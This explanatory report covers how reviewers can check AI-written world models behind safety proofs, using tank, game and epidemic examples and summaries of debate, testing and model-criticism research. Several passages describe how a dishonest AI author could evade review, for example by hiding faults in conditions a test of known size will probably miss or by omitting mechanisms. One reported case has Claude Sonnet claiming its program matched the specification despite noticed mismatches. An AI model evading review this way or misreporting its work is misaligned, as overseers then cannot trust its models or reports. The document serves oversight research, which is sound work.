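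Mathematicians also have a safeguard that reviewers of world models lack. A wrong definition will often make a theorem false, and then no proof of it will pass the checker. Xena considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification theorem is correct. But an error in a world model can make a safety proof easier. If the author leaves storms out of the tank model, for example, it is easier to prove that the tank never overflows. A successful proof is therefore poor evidence that the world model is complete, and a surprisingly easy one might be a reason to check the model again.

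### Certificates for behaviour over time

The asymmetry can also help with the verifier's own work. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies that a system has some property. Ammann expects AI systems to do the hard work of finding certificates while a small, trusted program checks them, and gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. The number falls at every step, so the system keeps moving towards the target.

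As an invented example, suppose one tank drains into another with half its floor area. Let y be how many centimetres the upper tank's level is above its target, and x the same for the lower tank, with negative values for levels below target. Each minute, a controller corrects half of each deviation. The upper deviation falls from y to y/2. Because the lower tank has half the floor area, the water that leaves the upper tank raises the lower level by y, so the lower deviation changes from x to x/2 + y.

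An obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function is x² + y², but it fails. If x = 0 and y = 1, then after a minute x = 1 and y = ½, and the sum rises from 1 to 1.25. A better candidate gives the upper tank more weight:

V = x² + 4y²

In one minute, V falls by

½x² + y² + (½x − y)²

This is a sum of squares, so it is positive unless both deviations are zero. Finding the weight of 4 required a search, which can take a great deal of computation in a system with thousands of variables. But anyone who knows school algebra can check the result, and the check covers every possible starting point without any simulation.

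The certificate also limits how high the water can rise. If the tanks start at x = 6 and y = 4, then V = 36 + 64 = 100. Since V never increases, x² never exceeds 100, so the water in the lower tank never rises more than 10 centimetres above its target.

Now suppose that leaves block the lower drain. Water still flows down from the upper tank, raising the lower level by 4 centimetres in the first minute, 2 in the next, then 1, and so on. The lower level climbs towards 14 centimetres above its target. The algebra is still correct, but it applies only to a tank with a working drain.

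A reviewer that thinks of leaves can change the rule for the lower tank to x + y and rerun the same quick check. With x = 6 and y = 4, V rises from 100 to 116, so the certificate fails. The reviewer can show this even if it could never have found the original certificate.

### Checking a model against data

A reviewer with access to data about the real system can compare the world model directly with reality. A mathematical theory describes when this takes less data than building the model would. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) introduces the theory with the example of a seller who claims to have collected good data and trained a good AI model, and a buyer who wants to know whether to believe the claim.

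The buyer can easily measure the model's accuracy. If it is right about 80% of the time, about 250 random examples are enough to confirm this to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is. It is harder to know whether 80% is good. It may be the best anyone could do, or the seller may have done a poor job and another model would reach 95%. Confirming that no better model exists would mean ruling out every alternative, and confirming that nothing important is missing poses a similar problem.

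Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied how much data a buyer needs in order to check such a claim when it does not trust the seller. Both sides can draw labelled examples from the same unknown distribution. In the usual formulation, they agree on a class of candidate models, and a model h counts as good if

error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any model in the class) + ε

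where the error is the probability of a wrong answer on a random example and ε is a small tolerance. An honest seller should be able to convince the buyer with high probability, and a dishonest seller, whatever it sends, should have only a small chance of getting a bad model accepted.

A simple case shows how a seller could prove that no much better model exists. Suppose that the candidate models all predict an overflow whenever the day's rainfall exceeds some cutoff. The seller offers a cutoff of 15 millimetres, which is wrong on 12% of days, and claims that every cutoff is wrong on at least 10%. As proof, it points to the 20-millimetre mark and states two facts:

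- On 10% of days, the tank overflowed with less than 20 millimetres of rain.
- On another 10% of days, it did not overflow although more than 20 millimetres fell.

Any cutoff of 20 or higher misses all the overflows in the first group, and any lower cutoff gives a false alarm on every day in the second group. So every cutoff is wrong on at least 10% of days. The buyer can confirm this by estimating just two percentages from random days.

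Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for one class of models, checking takes significantly fewer examples than learning, even if the seller sends only a single message. They also showed that for functions of yes-or-no inputs that can be described by a small number of simple patterns, the buyer can check the result using only random examples, while the seller chooses inputs and asks for the correct answers, which is like running experiments. But for another class, they found that checking takes about as many examples as learning.

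The second result looks especially promising for world models. A frontier AI could design and run many experiments on a real system, and a weaker reviewer might check its conclusions from ordinary records. But several of the theory's assumptions are hard to meet.

The most serious difficulty is that the proof covers only the agreed class of models. In the rainfall example, it rules out a better cutoff, but not a better model that also counts the leaves in the drain. Gaps in a world model are often variables that nobody included in the class.

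The theory also measures average error, which can hide an underfit regime. If ε is 1%, a world model that is wrong on one day in a thousand can count as good, even if the tank overflows on that day. And once an AI system starts to act, it can create conditions that were rare or absent in the records.

Finally, the reviewer must get its data from a source that the model's author does not control. For a real tank, developers can arrange this by giving the reviewer its own rain gauge. It would be much harder if the author had also selected or cleaned the data, and a good match with the data would then show little about whether the model is correct.

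### Making the author explain its work

A weak reviewer can also get help from the AI that wrote the world model, or from another AI of similar ability, by requiring explanations that the reviewer can check. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a strict version of this, in which a model is trained to prove each answer to a checking algorithm through an exchange of messages. This suits questions for which a program can define a correct answer. A program can't define what makes a world model complete, so an explanation of a world model has to rest partly on evidence.

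For each assumption in the tank model, developers could require the author to give its source, the conditions it covers, and an observation that would prove it wrong. For the maximum inflow, the author might cite a year of rainfall records and state that an inflow above 4 litres in any minute would refute the figure. The author does the laborious work of gathering the evidence, and the reviewer checks whether the records support the figure and whether that year had any storms.

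Developers could also ask the author to list the mechanisms it considered and left out, with reasons. If the author's reason for omitting a blocked drain is that staff clear it every week, a reviewer can check that by asking the staff. An honest author would probably reveal many simplifications this way, but a dishonest one could leave the drain off both lists, and the reviewer would be no better off.

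An explanation is only useful if it describes the thing under review. OpenAI's fluid proof came with a paper and Lean code, and a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Some of the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October have a similar mismatch. Xena counted 290 results with Lean code and found that in around 38, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so.

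Reviewers also have to be able to follow the explanation. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, as saying that the 166-page fluid paper "is not written for humans". Developers could link each part of a world model's explanation to specific lines of code, so that the reviewer could change those lines and check whether the predictions change as the explanation implies. Developers could then reject a world model whose explanation was wrong or unreadable, without having to establish whether the model itself was faulty.

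### Debate between two strong models

In a debate, two strong AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this as a safety method in 2018. If debate were used to review a world model, one AI would defend the model and the other would try to find a fault in it, with a reward for convincing the reviewer.

A reviewer working alone has to search for what the tank model might be missing. In a debate, the strong models would do that search and leave only the last step to the reviewer. For example, the critic might claim that storms can bring 9 litres a minute, and the defender might reply that the roof collects too little water for that. If the critic then gives the roof's area and the heaviest recorded rainfall, the reviewer can settle the disagreement by looking up both numbers and multiplying them.

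The critic could also write a rival world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate safety specifications differ, and the same technique would work for world models. If two tank models give different water levels for the same storm, the reviewer can check which is closer to what happened in the last such storm, without fully understanding either model.

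In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a text they could not read. The debaters could read the text and quote it in their arguments. Debate raised the accuracy of language model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The judges were disadvantaged by missing information rather than weaker reasoning, so the results do not show how debate would work across a large gap in reasoning ability.

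One objection is that a strong AI may win by being persuasive rather than right. A defender could draw attention away from storms with pages of accurate detail about evaporation, and a weak reviewer might mistake fluency for competence. The danger is greatest when the reviewer hears only one side, as when it reads an author's explanation of its own work.

Supporters of debate reply that persuasion is easier to resist when an equally able opponent can expose it. Khan and colleagues found some support for this. When they optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. A true claim may be easier to argue for when both sides can quote the evidence.

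That reply is convincing for faults the critic raises, but less so for gaps. In the experiment, the answer was somewhere in the text, and either debater could quote it. If neither AI thinks of leaves in the drain, neither will mention them. Two copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things, and if both are untrusted, the critic might find a fault and not report it. A critic from a different developer would reduce these risks, though models trained on similar data can still miss the same things.

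A reviewer can partly protect itself by treating every argument as a suggestion about what to check. If the critic says there was a storm, the reviewer can check the rain gauge, however well or badly the critic argued. The reviewer should give very little weight to a defender's assurance that it has thought of everything, because there is nothing to check it against.

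## How can tests expose conditions the model predicts badly?

A reviewer can look for underfit regimes by running the world model on data that its author has never seen. For the water tank, this takes five steps:

1. The developers freeze the world model so that the author can no longer change it.
2. The reviewer collects records from its own gauges. Each record gives the water level, the rainfall and the valve position at one minute, and the water level a minute later.
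3. The reviewer enters the first level, the rainfall and the valve position into the world model and runs it to get a predicted level.
4. It marks the prediction as wrong if it differs from the recorded level by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, such as half a litre.
5. It calculates the share of correct predictions, for all records together and then separately for dry days, ordinary rain and storms.

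A world model should be tested on held-out data, which are records its author has not seen, because a program can reproduce familiar data without capturing the process behind them. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes running code written by language models in a sandbox that does not contain the validation data, so the code cannot read them. Held-out data lose their value once the author learns which predictions failed, so a revised world model needs a test on new records.

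The breakdown in the last step matters because an average can hide conditions the model predicts badly. Suppose storms occur on one day in 200, and the world model is right 99.9% of the time on other days but only 20% of the time in storms. Its overall accuracy is still 99.5%. If the reviewer tests 50 storm days separately, it will find about 40 wrong predictions.

### A game model that passed its test and lost

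*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, July 2026) measured how much such a hidden fault can matter. The main experiment used a small chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added one rule: if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins.

A small version of GPT-5.4 then wrote code world models from records of about 40 games of random moves and instructions that left this rule out. The acceptance test, which a world model must pass before anyone uses it, required each program to reproduce every move in those records. Random games seldom last long enough for the rule to matter, and it decided only 76 of 3,000 (2.5%). Competent players protect their generals, so the rule decided about half of their games.

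To isolate the effect of the missing rule, the experiment used a hand-written stand-in that was correct in every other respect. It passed with 100% transition accuracy, meaning it gave the right next state for every recorded move. A planner, a program that chooses moves by simulating what might follow, then played 2,400 games with this model against an opponent whose model had all the rules. It scored an average of 0.404 per game, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both sides had all the rules. The stand-in treats any game that reaches move 100 as a draw, so saving pieces for the end gained the planner nothing in its simulations.

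The language model's own programs did worse. Nine of 20 passed the test, all on samples where the missing rule hadn't decided any game. They won 34.5% of their games. When the instructions included the rule, all 20 programs passed and won 47.1% of their games.

Measuring accuracy on the positions the planner considered would have given the testers little warning. The faulty model was right on at least 98% of those positions too, but the few it got wrong decided the game.

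A planner can also steer into conditions that the world model predicts badly. In his August follow-up, Aguilar Martín simulated a cart with a small reward on its left and a larger one on its right, behind a wall. When the world model left out the wall, the planner drove the cart into it in every episode and lost almost all the reward it could have earned. Only about 2% of the planner's queries to the world model fell in the region where random test runs could provably rule out such an error.

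### The chance of missing a rare condition

The July paper gives a formula for the harm to expect from this kind of test:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

- Rarity is the probability that one random test run triggers the omitted rule, so a rarer rule has a lower value.
- N is the number of independent random runs in the test.
- Play cost is the performance a planner loses by using the faulty model. In the board game it is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091.
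- Danger is the average loss that developers should expect if they rely on the test to catch the omission.

Each run misses the rule with probability 1 − rarity, so all N runs miss it with probability (1 − rarity)ᴺ. For the board game, where rarity is 0.0253, the formula gives:

| Random games in the test | Chance that all of them miss the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
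| 80 | 13% | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0005 |

The chance of a miss is exact as long as the runs are independent. The score lost in play is a measurement for one game and one planner, and it could be very different elsewhere. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, this loss can't exceed the probability that the planner consults the world model at least once where the model is wrong. A fault therefore lowers the score only if the planner consults the model in the faulty region, and if it always does, the loss could be as large as the full score.

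Only fresh runs count towards N. The board-game experiment used the same 40 games to write and test the programs, so repeating the test on them would have added nothing. Aguilar Martín shows that if a reviewer draws another 40 games of its own, the two samples are equivalent to a single sample of 80. The chance that the rule appears in neither is then 13%.

The formula can also tell a reviewer how many runs it needs. To have a 95% chance of meeting a regime at least once, it needs

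N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − rarity)

A test needs about 2,995 random runs to have a 95% chance of including a condition that occurs in one of 1,000 runs, and about 3 million for a condition that occurs in one of a million. An author that anticipates the size of the test can therefore hide a fault in a condition the test will probably miss. For example, a test of 2,000 random runs has a 98% chance of missing a condition that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

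The danger arises when a condition is rare in testing but common in use, and not every world model has such a condition. In small games with complete rules, the models that passed the random test were also right, with at most tiny exceptions, on the positions the planner visited. The July paper confirmed this for one model of tic-tac-toe by checking all 5,478 reachable positions. Connect Four was safe because the extra rules that strongly affected skilled play each came up in at least 12% of random games, so a test of 40 games would miss any given one less than 1% of the time.

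### Directed and stratified tests

A reviewer can reach a rare regime much faster with directed tests than with random ones. If directed tests reach the regime in 20% of runs, the reviewer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 2,995 random runs.

A second game in the July paper, called Beacon, shows how large the difference can be. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. Each turn has one safe move, which depends on the player's type, and any other move loses at once. After eight safe moves each, the players guess each other's type, which their moves have already revealed. Competent players always reach the guessing round, but random players survive all 16 moves only once in 65,536 games.

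Aguilar Martín wrote a world model of Beacon by hand and planted a fault that reversed the opponent's reported type in the final round only. A test using 2,000 random games compared the model with the true game 8,156 times and found no errors. A planner using the model then lost all 1,200 of its games. When a game played by a competent planner replaced one of the random games, the test found four errors and rejected the model.

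The guided game came from a planner that had the true rules, and Aguilar Martín knew where the fault was. The result therefore shows how much it matters to test the right conditions, but a reviewer would have to work out which conditions those are. The suspect model played no part in generating the guided game, so it could not steer the test away from its own fault. Reviewers of untrusted work could also generate their tests without the suspect model.

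A reviewer without a true model can still watch which conditions the AI system enters when it plans with the suspect world model, and test those conditions in reality. For the cart, this would expose the missing wall on the first drive to the right. This method is less reliable against an author that can predict the procedure, so the reviewer should also choose some conditions from its own knowledge of tanks and weather, and keep some random tests for conditions it has not thought of. The chances of a miss multiply, so if the reviewer uses 1,000 random runs and 10 directed ones to look for the one-in-1,000 regime above, the chance that they all miss it is 0.37 × 0.11, or about 4%.

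Stratified testing is a more systematic way to reach rare conditions. The reviewer divides the possible conditions into bands, such as ranges of daily rainfall, and runs a fixed number of tests in each band, however seldom it occurs. This requires a decision about how wide the bands can be. Aguilar Martín proves a result that helps when outcomes change smoothly. Suppose that neither the real outcome nor the predicted one changes by more than L when a condition changes by one unit. If the world model is wrong by η at some point, then it is wrong by more than the tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

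(η − ε) / 2L

For example, suppose that an extra millimetre of rain changes the tank's real and predicted levels by at most half a litre each, so the gap between them changes by at most 1 litre. If the world model is wrong by 6 litres at 40 millimetres of rain and the tolerance is 1 litre, the distance is 5 millimetres. Any test between 35 and 45 millimetres would expose the error, so testing at intervals of less than 10 millimetres would be certain to find it.

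Sudden changes have no such limit. A drain that blocks at a certain rainfall, like a wall that stops a cart, can cause a large error in a very narrow range of conditions. The number of combinations can also be too large to test in full, since dividing each of six conditions into ten bands gives a million. The reviewer then has to choose which combinations to test, and that choice again depends on its knowledge of the system.

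### Why more examples did not repair the omission

Finding a fault did not mean that the language model could fix it. In the board game, tests on positions from competent play did reveal that a rule was missing, but examples of the rule in action did not teach it to the language models that wrote the programs. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* reports several attempts:

- Two sizes of GPT-5.4 received 54 real examples and had 12 rounds to correct their programs. Neither program included the rule afterwards.
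- With batches of 200 new games in every round, all 20 programs from each size still lacked the rule.
- In 12 further attempts, the feedback printed the correct result beside the program's wrong one. In nine of these, the language model fixed everything except the missing rule, and none of the 12 programs contained it.
- With 120 artificial examples, many of them from positions that could not arise in play, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 0.004.

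The language model coded the rule correctly at the first attempt when the instructions stated it, but did not infer it from examples. In a small check, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatches but concluded that its program "already matched the specification".

Later results are more mixed, because in the August experiments GPT-5 models recovered the simplest rules from examples. A reviewer that finds a failure should try to name the missing mechanism, then test the revised model again. If it only returns the failed cases, an honest author may not understand them, and a dishonest one learns exactly which cases to patch.

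### When nobody has the true model

In all of these experiments, the testers could compare the model with the true game. They could start the game from any position, run it thousands of times and get an exact answer each time. A reviewer of a real-world model usually has only measurements, which may be noisy, scarce or missing for the conditions that matter.

A single mismatch proves that the model is wrong if the reviewer has exact answers, but with noisy gauges it may be measurement error, and a real fault may look like noise. If noise hides the fault in half of the runs that reach it, the reviewer needs 5,990 random runs instead of 2,995, or 29 directed runs instead of 14. With a wider tolerance, the reviewer gets fewer false alarms from noise but misses more real errors.

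Scarce data make it hard to tell a fault from bad luck. Suppose the records contain three storms and the world model predicts too low a level in all of them. A model whose errors were equally likely to go either way would do this one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence of a fault. If the model predicted too low a level in ten storms out of ten, the chance would be about one in 1,000, and the reviewer could be fairly sure that it underestimates the level during storms.

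If the records contain no storms, someone has to create storm conditions to test the world model. Engineers can pump 9 litres a minute into a tank and watch the level, but nobody can safely start an epidemic or a bank run for a test.

Some tests need neither new data nor a true model. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues studied AI-written simulators of business processes and built Vouch, a tool that checks whether a simulator responds to changes as the written rules require. In the loan process, Vouch adds an hour to one applicant's work. That applicant's results must then change, while everything that happened earlier must stay the same. The simulator that assumed one day for every applicant fails this test because its results don't change.

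Vouch accepted only five of the 207 wrong answers that had passed the check against recorded history, using about 1.5 simulator runs per question. Nearly all of the improvement came from aiming the tests at the change in question, since general tests still let 205 through. However, Vouch also did not accept 7.1% of the correct answers.

The researchers also tried language models as judges, including one that could run the simulator before deciding. That judge, based on Claude Haiku, ran the simulator for only 42% of the answers and judged the rest by reading. When it accepted as many answers as Vouch, 1.4% of them were wrong, while Vouch accepted no wrong answers on that sample. Developers who want an AI reviewer to test a world model may therefore have to require it to run the tests. A version using the stronger Claude Sonnet accepted no wrong answers, but it judged only 32 answers in the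 main test.

Vouch depends on a document that states the process's rules correctly. If the document for the tank omits blocked drains, every test based on it will omit them too. Someone also has to write the tests for each kind of change. When a rule in the loan or pharmacy process changed, every simulator failed the history check, so Vouch withheld every answer. It could have safely given nearly half of them by comparing them with a language model's own reading of the rules.

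Where there are no data and no reliable rules, the reviewer can at least limit where people use the world model. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* for AI models that generate video of simulated traffic to test self-driving cars. Developers would declare which conditions the training data cover and how far ahead the simulator can predict. The simulator would have to detect and reject anything outside those limits. The tank model, for example, could reject days with more than 30 millimetres of rain if the records include no wetter days.

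The declared limits have to cover actions as well as weather. If human operators have always opened the valve early in a storm, the records contain little evidence of what happens when an AI system opens it late. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving simulators and found that the one with the more realistic video followed the driver's actions less well. They acknowledge that general methods for declaring such limits and reliably detecting inputs outside them do not yet exist, and that real failure data are scarce.

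### Posterior predictive checks

Many world models predict probabilities, and a single outcome can't show that a probability is wrong. A posterior predictive check deals with this by asking whether data simulated from the model resemble the real data. "Posterior" refers to the parameter values that remain plausible after someone has fitted the model to the data. The check has four steps:

1. The reviewer draws plausible parameter values and uses the model to simulate many datasets, each as large as the real one.
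2. It chooses a test statistic T, which is a number that summarises some feature of a dataset, such as its average or its largest value.
3. It calculates T for the real data and for every simulated dataset.
4. It works out how unusual the real value would be if the model were right:

p = (number of simulated datasets with T at least as large as the real T) / (number of simulated datasets)

A value of p near 0 or 1 means that the model seldom produces data like the real data in that respect.

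Suppose the reviewer has a year of records for the tank and uses the world model to simulate 1,000 years. The average inflow is at least as large as the real average in 480 of them, so p = 0.48, and a reviewer that checked only the average would find no problem. In the real year, the largest inflow in any minute was 9 litres. Only 3 of the 1,000 simulated years reach that, so p = 0.003. The world model gets average rainfall right but badly underestimates storms.

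The choice of statistic determines what a check can find. As *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (2016) explains, such checks can reveal where a model is wrong but can never establish that it is true. They also tend to be lenient because they test the model on the same data used to fit it, so held-out data give a stricter test.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how well these methods work on probabilistic programs. They created 200 faulty programs by planting 14 kinds of statistical error, such as assuming that outliers are much rarer than they are. Every program ran, so ordinary software tests caught none of them. Posterior predictive checks combined with checks of the fitting process rejected 62% of the faulty programs. This rose to 78% when the researchers also compared each program's predictions on held-out data with those of a small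 library of standard models, and to 88% when they compared them with those of the correct program. In each case, the checks also rejected 2% of the sound programs.

A reviewer of a real-world model would not have the correct program, so 62% to 78% is the more relevant range. Even that range comes from small, standard statistical models with well-known kinds of planted errors. But errors like these also arise naturally. When language models wrote programs from scratch, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, depending on the language model.

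Xu and colleagues also describe what the checks miss. A model can pass by making predictions so wide that they cover almost any data, though this may be harmless if the model is a sound over-approximation. A more serious problem is that two models can predict the same data from different causes. Suppose an operator always sounds a siren before opening the valve. A world model in which the siren itself lowers the water would fit the records perfectly, but it would fail as soon as an AI system sounded the siren without opening the valve.

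### Language models that write the tests

Choosing a revealing test statistic used to require an expert. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo instead. GPT-4 Turbo read a statistical model's code and a description of the data, then wrote test statistics as short Python programs. Ordinary software ran a posterior predictive check with each one, so the language model proposed the tests but did not decide whether the discrepancies were real.

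In one experiment, the model under review predicted radon levels in houses but ignored whether each measurement came from the basement or the first floor. CriticAL produced 20 criticisms, and five passed a strict statistical test. Four of those five identified the missing floor variable. A language model that directly criticised the predictions gave generic advice, and revisions based on that advice often added irrelevant variables.

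CriticAL often divided the data before calculating a statistic. For example, it compared the spread of radon readings in basements with the spread on first floors. This stratified testing of existing data exposed errors that did not show in the overall figures. On real datasets, revisions guided by CriticAL clearly improved on models written by human experts in 82% of cases. But the language model did not see the data or the predictions themselves. In one case it failed to give useful advice about a model that could predict negative values for a quantity that was never negative.

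A reviewer that runs many tests will reject some sound models by chance. With 24 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a sound model has a 71% chance of failing at least one. Li and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of the 24 tests would use a threshold of about 0.2%. This limits false alarms but makes real faults harder to detect, particularly when data are scarce. A few well-chosen tests are therefore better than many arbitrary ones.

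Newer systems also collect the data they need. *auto-psych* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) adapts CriticAL's critic for psychology experiments on which sequences of coin flips look random to people. The critic writes eight test statistics in each round. Another AI agent proposes 100 to 300 questions for participants, and the system ranks them by how well the answers should distinguish rival models. It then recruits people online and runs the experiment.

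Each experiment had 40 participants and took less than an hour. In three series of experiments, the system found models that fitted people's answers better than four simplified theories from the literature, although in one series the improvement was slight. The researchers also generated answers from a model they had chosen and hidden from the system, and the system came closer to it than any of the theories it had started with. The system did noticeably worse when they removed the loop in which the critic finds faults and another agent revises the model.

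If two world models of a tank make different predictions only when the valve opens late, a reviewer using the same method would open it late in the next experiment. A prompt in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) takes the simpler approach of asking a language model to choose an experiment by considering where the current model is most likely to be wrong. Both approaches need experiments that are cheap and safe to run.

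GPT-4 Turbo is far behind today's frontier models but could already write useful tests, which is encouraging for the use of weaker reviewers. However, those tests examined fairly simple models that nobody had designed to evade them. A capable language model can also choose the wrong test. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes GPT-5.4's analysis of a question about cancer genetics. GPT-5.4 identified outliers in the data but used a method that outliers can distort, and it reported an effect that the data did not support. A rank-based test, which outliers affect much less, found no significant effect. Developers could reduce this risk by having statisticians approve a set of methods in advance and letting the reviewer choose only which conditions and features to test.

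## How can a reviewer notice a missing mechanism or an implausible simplification?

Records can't show how a world model performs in conditions nobody has recorded, such as a storm worse than any so far. But a reviewer can still examine how the model works. Five checks need no data from the conditions in question. Here is how each would apply to the water tank:

| Check | Example for the tank | Faults it can find | Knowledge it requires |
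|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved quantities and units | Does every litre that enters either stay or leave by a named route? | Coding errors, mismatched units, invented sources and exits | Which quantities the real system conserves |
| Limiting cases | What happens to the inflow if the rainfall doubles? | Simplifications that fail at extremes | How the real system behaves at extremes |
| Sensitivity to each assumption | Does the proof survive a higher maximum inflow? | Implausible simplifications that affect the conclusion | A plausible range for each assumption |
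| A list of mechanisms from the scientific literature | Which causes of overflow have engineers described? | Gaps | Wide reading in the field |
| A cruder model that the reviewer builds | What is the roof area times the heaviest rain? | Large errors in either model | Enough skill to build something simple |

### How the five checks work

Checking units requires the least knowledge of the subject being modeled. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) recalls that NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software produced figures in pound-force-seconds and the navigation system required newton-seconds. A program can find such a mismatch without any information about orbits.

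But a world model can use consistent units, account for every litre and still be wrong about storms. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written physics simulations, acknowledges that a simulation can pass some of its physics checks and still depart from the situation it is meant to represent. Similarly, *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) notes that, among planted errors, simple algebra can expose a flipped sign but not a formula applied outside its valid range, because the algebra is still consistent.

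Limiting cases can catch some of these errors. If the reviewer doubles the rainfall in the tank model and the inflow stays at 4 litres a minute, the model has a cap on inflow that needs an explanation. The reviewer can notice this without knowing the correct inflow. Software testers use a related method called metamorphic testing, in which they check a known relation between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same answer for x and π − x. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) discusses the method for complex software such as Covasim, an epidemic simulator, because testers seldom know what the correct output would be. Testers have to supply the relations, however, and *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, warns that they can miss important ones.

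A sensitivity test shows which assumptions matter. The tank proof holds for any maximum inflow up to 6 litres a minute, because the open valve drains 6. Above that, a long enough storm fills the tank. The reviewer only has to judge whether an inflow above 6 litres a minute is plausible, which is easier than finding the exact maximum. But the test only covers assumptions that appear in the model. If the model leaves out drain blockage, the reviewer has no blockage parameter to vary. Changing one assumption at a time can also miss faults that appear only when two change together, and 20 assumptions make 190 pairs.

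A list of mechanisms can reveal an omission such as the blocked drain. The reviewer should write the list before reading the world model, so that the author's choices can't influence it. Language models are well suited to this task because their training data is broader than any single expert's reading, but they may also miss mechanisms that the literature overlooks.

For the cruder model, suppose the roof above the tank covers 9 square metres and cloudbursts in the region bring 1 millimetre of rain a minute. One millimetre on one square metre is a litre, so the inflow is 9 litres a minute, more than twice the author's figure. The disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, but the reviewer only has to look up the roof area and the rainfall rate. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both models might make the same textbook assumption.

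### An epidemic model that fits the first wave

Epidemiologists often divide a population into three groups. S is the share of people who can catch an infection, I is the share who have it, and R is the share who have recovered and are immune. In the simplest model, people move from S to I to R and then stay in R.

Suppose an author writes this model for an AI system that plans hospital capacity. The specification requires that at most 1% of people have the infection at any time after the first year. Infections last ten days on average. The basic reproduction number (how many people one case infects when everyone is susceptible) is 2.

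If one person in 10,000 has the infection at the start, the simplest model predicts a single wave that peaks with about 15% of people infected at once and infects about 80% in total. After the wave, each remaining case infects 0.4 others on average, because only 20% of people are still susceptible. The infection therefore dies out well within the year, and the proof succeeds.

Now suppose that immunity lasts a year on average, and ignore births and deaths. The fuller model needs a flow from R back to S:

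dS/dt = −βSI + ωR

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI − ωR

Here γ is the recovery rate (1/10 per day), ω is the rate at which people lose immunity (1/365 per day), and β is the infection rate. The basic reproduction number, β/γ, is 2, so β is 0.2 per day. The simplest model uses the same equations with ω = 0.

A reviewer can barely tell the two models apart using records of the first wave. At the peak, about 35% of people have recovered, so only about 0.1% of the population loses immunity each day, while about 1.5% catches the infection.

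In the long run, the models give very different answers. The level at which the fuller model settles follows in three steps:

1. The infected share is constant when βSI = γI. Dividing by I gives S = γ/β = 1/2.
2. The recovered share is constant when γI = ωR, so R = (γ/ω)I = 36.5 × I.
3. The three shares add up to 1, so 1/2 + I + 36.5 × I = 1. This gives I = 0.5/37.5 = 0.0133, or about 1.3%.

In a city of a million, the number of infected people would settle at about 13,300 after a series of shrinking waves. Near the end, the waves come a little over a year apart, and each is about a third as large as the one before. The specification fails, even though the proof from the simplest model contains no mistake.

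Several of the checks would miss this gap. In the simplest model, the three shares always add up to one, every rate has the right units, and the infection fades when the reproduction number is below 1, as it should. A sensitivity test on the stated numbers would even be falsely reassuring, because the infection eventually dies out for any reproduction number and any length of infection.

A reviewer can find the missing mechanism by asking how people leave each group. In the simplest model, people leave the susceptible group (S) by catching the infection and the infected group (I) by recovering, but nothing takes anyone out of the recovered group (R). The model therefore assumes lifelong immunity, though this isn't written anywhere in the code. A reviewer who knows that colds and influenza keep returning could also notice a problem by asking what the model predicts after ten years, but the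 answer would not identify the missing mechanism.

The reviewer doesn't need to know how long immunity really lasts. If it lasts L days on average, the infected share settles at

I = ½ × 10/(10 + L)

This is at most 1% only if L is at least 490 days. The reviewer can ask the author for evidence that immunity lasts at least 16 months. Records of a single wave that ended within a year can't provide that evidence.

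### Do language models notice what is absent?

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether language models notice omissions. It removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which items were missing. Having the complete original made the task easy, but the best average F1 score was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

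The models found inserted text much more easily than missing text. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter books, three of the models scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The researchers suggest that a language model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Consistent with this, scores rose by an average of 35.7% when a placeholder marked each gap. A reviewer of a world model has no placeholders and no complete original to compare it with.

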